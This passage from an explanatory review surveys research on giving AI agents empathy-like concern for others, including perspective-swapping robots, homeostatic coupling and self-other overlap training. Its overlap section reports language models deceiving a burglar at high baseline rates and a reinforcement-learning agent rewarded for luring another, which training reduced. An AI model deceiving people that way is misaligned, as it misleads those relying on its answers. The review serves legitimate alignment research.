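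The robot learns an ordinary estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that action $a$ will bring in situation $s$. After each action, a program also constructs an imaginary situation $\tilde{s}$ in which the robot and the cat have changed places. A second estimate, which controls the robot's behavior, is trained towards the target

$$y = \beta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right) + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s},a')$$

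where $\beta$ is the robot's selfishness. Suppose rushing past the cat is worth 10 to the robot but only 2 from the cat's position, while waiting is worth 8 from both. A completely selfish robot rushes. With $\beta = 0.5$, the values are 6 and 8, so the robot waits.

Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats but took longer to learn to survive, because harming the cat removes the only danger in the room. In another environment, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to its owner than the one before. The two shared the rewards most equally when $\beta$ was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

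The robot applies its own values to the cat, as in Millidge's generalization account, but it can't unlearn this because only its own experiences, not the imagined ones, correct $Q$. This restriction serves the same function as the gate in Byrnes's account, although here the designers imposed it. Their program also locates the cat and makes the swap, even when the cat is out of the robot's sight. Finally, the robot assumes that the cat shares its tastes. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which wouldn't benefit a cat.

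Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, in *EMOTE*, dropped the assumption of shared tastes. A person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand someone enjoying liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. Their system does this with a network that takes the situation $s_i$ facing the other agent and produces an altered version $s_e$. Training reduces

$$L = (1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(a_i, \pi(s_e)\big) + \delta\,\lVert s_i - s_e\rVert_1$$

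The first term is small if the learner would probably take the other agent's actual action ($a_i$) in the altered situation. The second discourages unnecessary alterations, and $\delta$ sets the balance between them. In games where each agent collects pellets of its own color, the network learned to repaint the other agent's pellets in the learner's color. The learner can then use its own values for the repainted scene to estimate how much reward the other agent is getting.

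The designers added these inferred rewards to the learner's own. In one game, the other agent was locked behind a door that only the learner could open. A selfish learner opened it in 44% of games, and two versions of EMOTE did so in 83% and 99%. When the door blocked one of the other agent's pellets, the rate rose from 9% for the selfish learner to about 40% with EMOTE. In a hostile game that rewarded the learner for harming the other agent, the harm rate was 50% for the selfish learner and 24% and 17% for the two versions of EMOTE. In a second hostile game, consideration for the other agent lowered the learner's win rate from 73% when selfish to about 45% with EMOTE.

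The method needs a record of what the other agent perceives and does, and it works only if the two agents' goals correspond. It also keeps understanding separate from concern, since the learner could have inferred the other agent's rewards and ignored them if the designers had not added them to its own.

### Sharing another's needs

Yoshida and Man (2025) tested that separation directly in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their simplest world imitates an experiment in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat or pass food to a partner that cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

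An agent's drive $D$ measures how far its body is from a healthy state, and its reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next. Low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy about 0.05. In the coupled version, the possessor's drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Eating when hungry therefore lowers the drive by 2.94, and feeding a hungry partner lowers it by 1.47.

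A possessor that could observe its partner's energy rarely passed food if its own drive did not depend on that energy. When its drive did depend on the partner's energy, it kept both agents fed. If it couldn't observe that energy, it passed food far more often than necessary. If it could, it passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it. Observation alone also failed in two larger worlds, where agents had to carry food to each other.

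The agent that sees its partner's hunger but doesn't help resembles a person with psychopathy, but the reward made this result almost inevitable. Because the agent earns reward only for changes in its drive, its total reward for a game is roughly its starting drive minus its final drive, however long the game lasts. A partner's death therefore barely reduces a selfish agent's total reward. If the partner found food for the possessor, a selfish possessor might learn to keep the partner alive.

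The next experiment comes closer to biology. The possessor no longer received the partner's energy, only an "expression" of five numbers that a fixed network computed from it. Both agents had the same expression network. The possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression by reducing

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{dec}(v_n) - s_n\big)^2$$

where $v_n$ is its expression, $s_n$ its energy and $\mathrm{dec}$ the learned decoder. It then applied the decoder to the partner. Rats may learn what a cry means in much the same way, by hearing their own cries while they are afraid.

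In a world where the possessor carried food along a row of five squares, games lasted about 350 steps when it only observed the partner, about 2,100 with the coupled drive alone, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both observation and coupling. With an untrained decoder, games still lasted about 1,600 steps with coupling alone and just over 1,100 with both. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and do not explain it. Perhaps almost any readout that varies with the partner's energy gives the possessor some incentive to regulate that energy. If so, helping in this world is weak evidence that the possessor has decoded the partner's expression correctly.

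### Units that respond to both agents

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for shared representations in small networks trained without an empathy-like reward. The networks learned to play Frog in a game where Frog and Toad cross rough ground, run out of energy and can make progress only if both keep moving. A program labeled the best action in each of about six million game states, so the networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards.

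Wyrick scored each unit by the smaller of two increases in its activity, when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. In one network with two hidden layers of 17 units, four first-layer units responded clearly to both. However, these four mainly fed a second-layer unit that favored leaping, which gets Frog itself past the rough ground. A different second-layer unit triggered helping, and its only positive inputs came from units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's. A third second-layer unit received both kinds of input and also favored helping.

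In this network, then, shared representation mostly served self-protection. The game's code may also have encouraged the sharing by marking both characters' distress with the number 9. In the training run that Wyrick plots, the average score peaked early and declined as the network's errors fell, which is what Byrnes's objection to Millidge predicts.

### Self-other overlap training

Another method makes the two representations more alike on purpose. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, cite evidence that extreme altruists show more overlap between their brain responses to their own and others' distress, and that people with psychopathic traits show less. They trained language models on pairs of prompts. In one, "you" plan to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal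 it and you have to suggest a room to him. Training reduces the mean squared difference in activity at one layer,

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(A^{\text{self}}_k - A^{\text{other}}_k\right)^2$$

where $A^{\text{self}}_k$ and $A^{\text{other}}_k$ are the $k$th of $d$ activity values for the two prompts.

In the main test, the model's goal is to steal a valuable object, and a burglar named Bob asks which room the object is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

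| Test | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Seven reworded versions (average) | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability by about 5% but did not lower Mistral's. The models could still tell themselves from Bob after training. When asked where Bob believed an object was, two still answered perfectly and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time.

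These are large effects from a little training, and the loss never specifies which room is the right answer. But similar representations don't give the model a motive to help Bob, because nothing in the loss rewards his success or penalizes his failure. In the training prompts, a person who wants the object would naturally direct herself to the right room, and the model may have learned to answer for Bob as it would for "you". It would then be honest with Bob only as long as it would be honest with itself. The loss is also symmetrical, so a model could reduce it by misdirecting itself as well as Bob. The test doesn't measure concern either, since a model that cared about burglary victims would be unlikely to direct Bob to the valuables.

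A second experiment with small reinforcement learners shows how overlap can even work against concern. A blue agent had information about which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent without that information followed blue. Blue earned extra reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues took blue's "self" activity from moments when red was out of range, and its "other" activity from the same observations edited to put red nearby. Training made the two more alike while keeping blue's movements close to what they had been. Blue then behaved much like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception, although it still earned the reward for luring.

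But an agent whose activity is the same whether or not red is present is ignoring red, so it can't lure red anywhere or notice that red needs help. This also explains why overlap distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones with 94% to 100% accuracy, since the honest agents had no reason to keep track of red.

### Maternal instincts and other built-in drives

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued at a conference in Las Vegas that people will not be able to keep more intelligent machines submissive. He said the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so developers should try to give machines something like maternal instincts. He admitted he did not know how to do this.

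The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed at the same conference, calling instead for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection is partly about what relationship people should want with AI, since a good mother often overrules her child. The animal evidence raises a different problem, because parental care can be too narrow or misdirected. A ewe devoted to her own lamb is hostile to other lambs, and reed warblers raise cuckoo chicks. A machine would need some signal that identifies all people, and only people, as the ones to care for.

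Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants machines that can act only to achieve objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans. In a design he published in 2022, a fixed module computes an "intrinsic cost", and a critic learns to predict it. This pairing closely resembles an innate circuit with a learned predictor. Byrnes objected in 2023 that the design leaves the hardest part unsolved, because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably make such a machine care about people.

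Byrnes's plan to copy the human circuits would give engineers a working example to imitate, but he can't yet specify those circuits in enough detail to build them. The agents above implement only a simplified version of his proposal. In Yoshida and Man's drive, for example, a constant 0.5 replaces both the friend-or-enemy variable and momentary arousal, so the agent can't come to treat its partner as an enemy, and its interest in the partner can't fade.

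*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a drive toward kindness for language models. The model would write a reply, write the other person's next message, swap the names in the conversation, and learn from the reward the other person would have received in the model's place. Hewson reports no experiment and acknowledges that the model would assume people want what it wants and might treat helping one person hurt another as kindness.

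*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes an adaptive drive module for AI agents, though not one for concern about others. In a simulated dish, simple controllers lasted longer and left more mutated copies if they kept a body near food. In the first version of the world, they evolved a constant backward push instead of steering by their sensors. Together with some built-in guidance, this push held the body just inside the feeding area. If developers selected a caring drive by its results, it could likewise end up depending on something other than care.

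### What the designers supplied

Caring about another agent requires at least three things: knowing which part of the world is the other agent, registering its state, and having a reason to improve that state.

| System | What identifies the other | What indicates its state | What makes the state matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | A program that locates it | The robot's own learned values, after a programmed swap | A fixed weight |
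| Senadeera and colleagues | A separate record of its situations and actions | A learned translation into the learner's own terms | A fixed weight |
| Yoshida and Man | A separate input for the partner | Its true energy, or a decoder trained on the possessor's own body | A fixed weight |
| Wyrick | Number codes in the input | A number code for distress | Labels for the best action |
| Carauleanu and colleagues (language models) | Paired prompts about "you" and Bob | Nothing added by the training | Only the goals in the prompt |

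The agents did most of their own learning in the third column. These results are encouraging for transfer because they show that an ordinary network can use what it learns from its own rewards or bodily states to interpret another agent. But they relied heavily on assumed or built-in similarity between the agents. Bussmann's robot assumed that the cat shared its values, and the possessor and its partner had identical expression networks. A person's face and a machine's internal state have no such match, so a decoder that a machine trained on itself might be useless for reading people.

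The experiments provide almost no evidence about the grounding problem, because the designers had already separated the other agent from everything else in the input. The experiments with language models come closest to addressing it, since the models had learned concepts of people and theft from text. But the researchers chose the pairs of prompts used to identify those concepts, and the training attached no reward to the concepts.

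A harder version of the food-sharing experiment could test the missing step. The possessor would see only camera images of its partner, furniture and other moving things. A crude built-in cue, such as three dark blobs, would sometimes mark the partner, and the coupled drive would operate only through predictors the possessor had to learn. The researchers would then hide the partner behind a wall and turn on a light that the possessor had learned to associate with the partner's hunger. If the possessor carried food to the hidden partner, it would be doing something close to what the woman does when she hears about Anna's leg.
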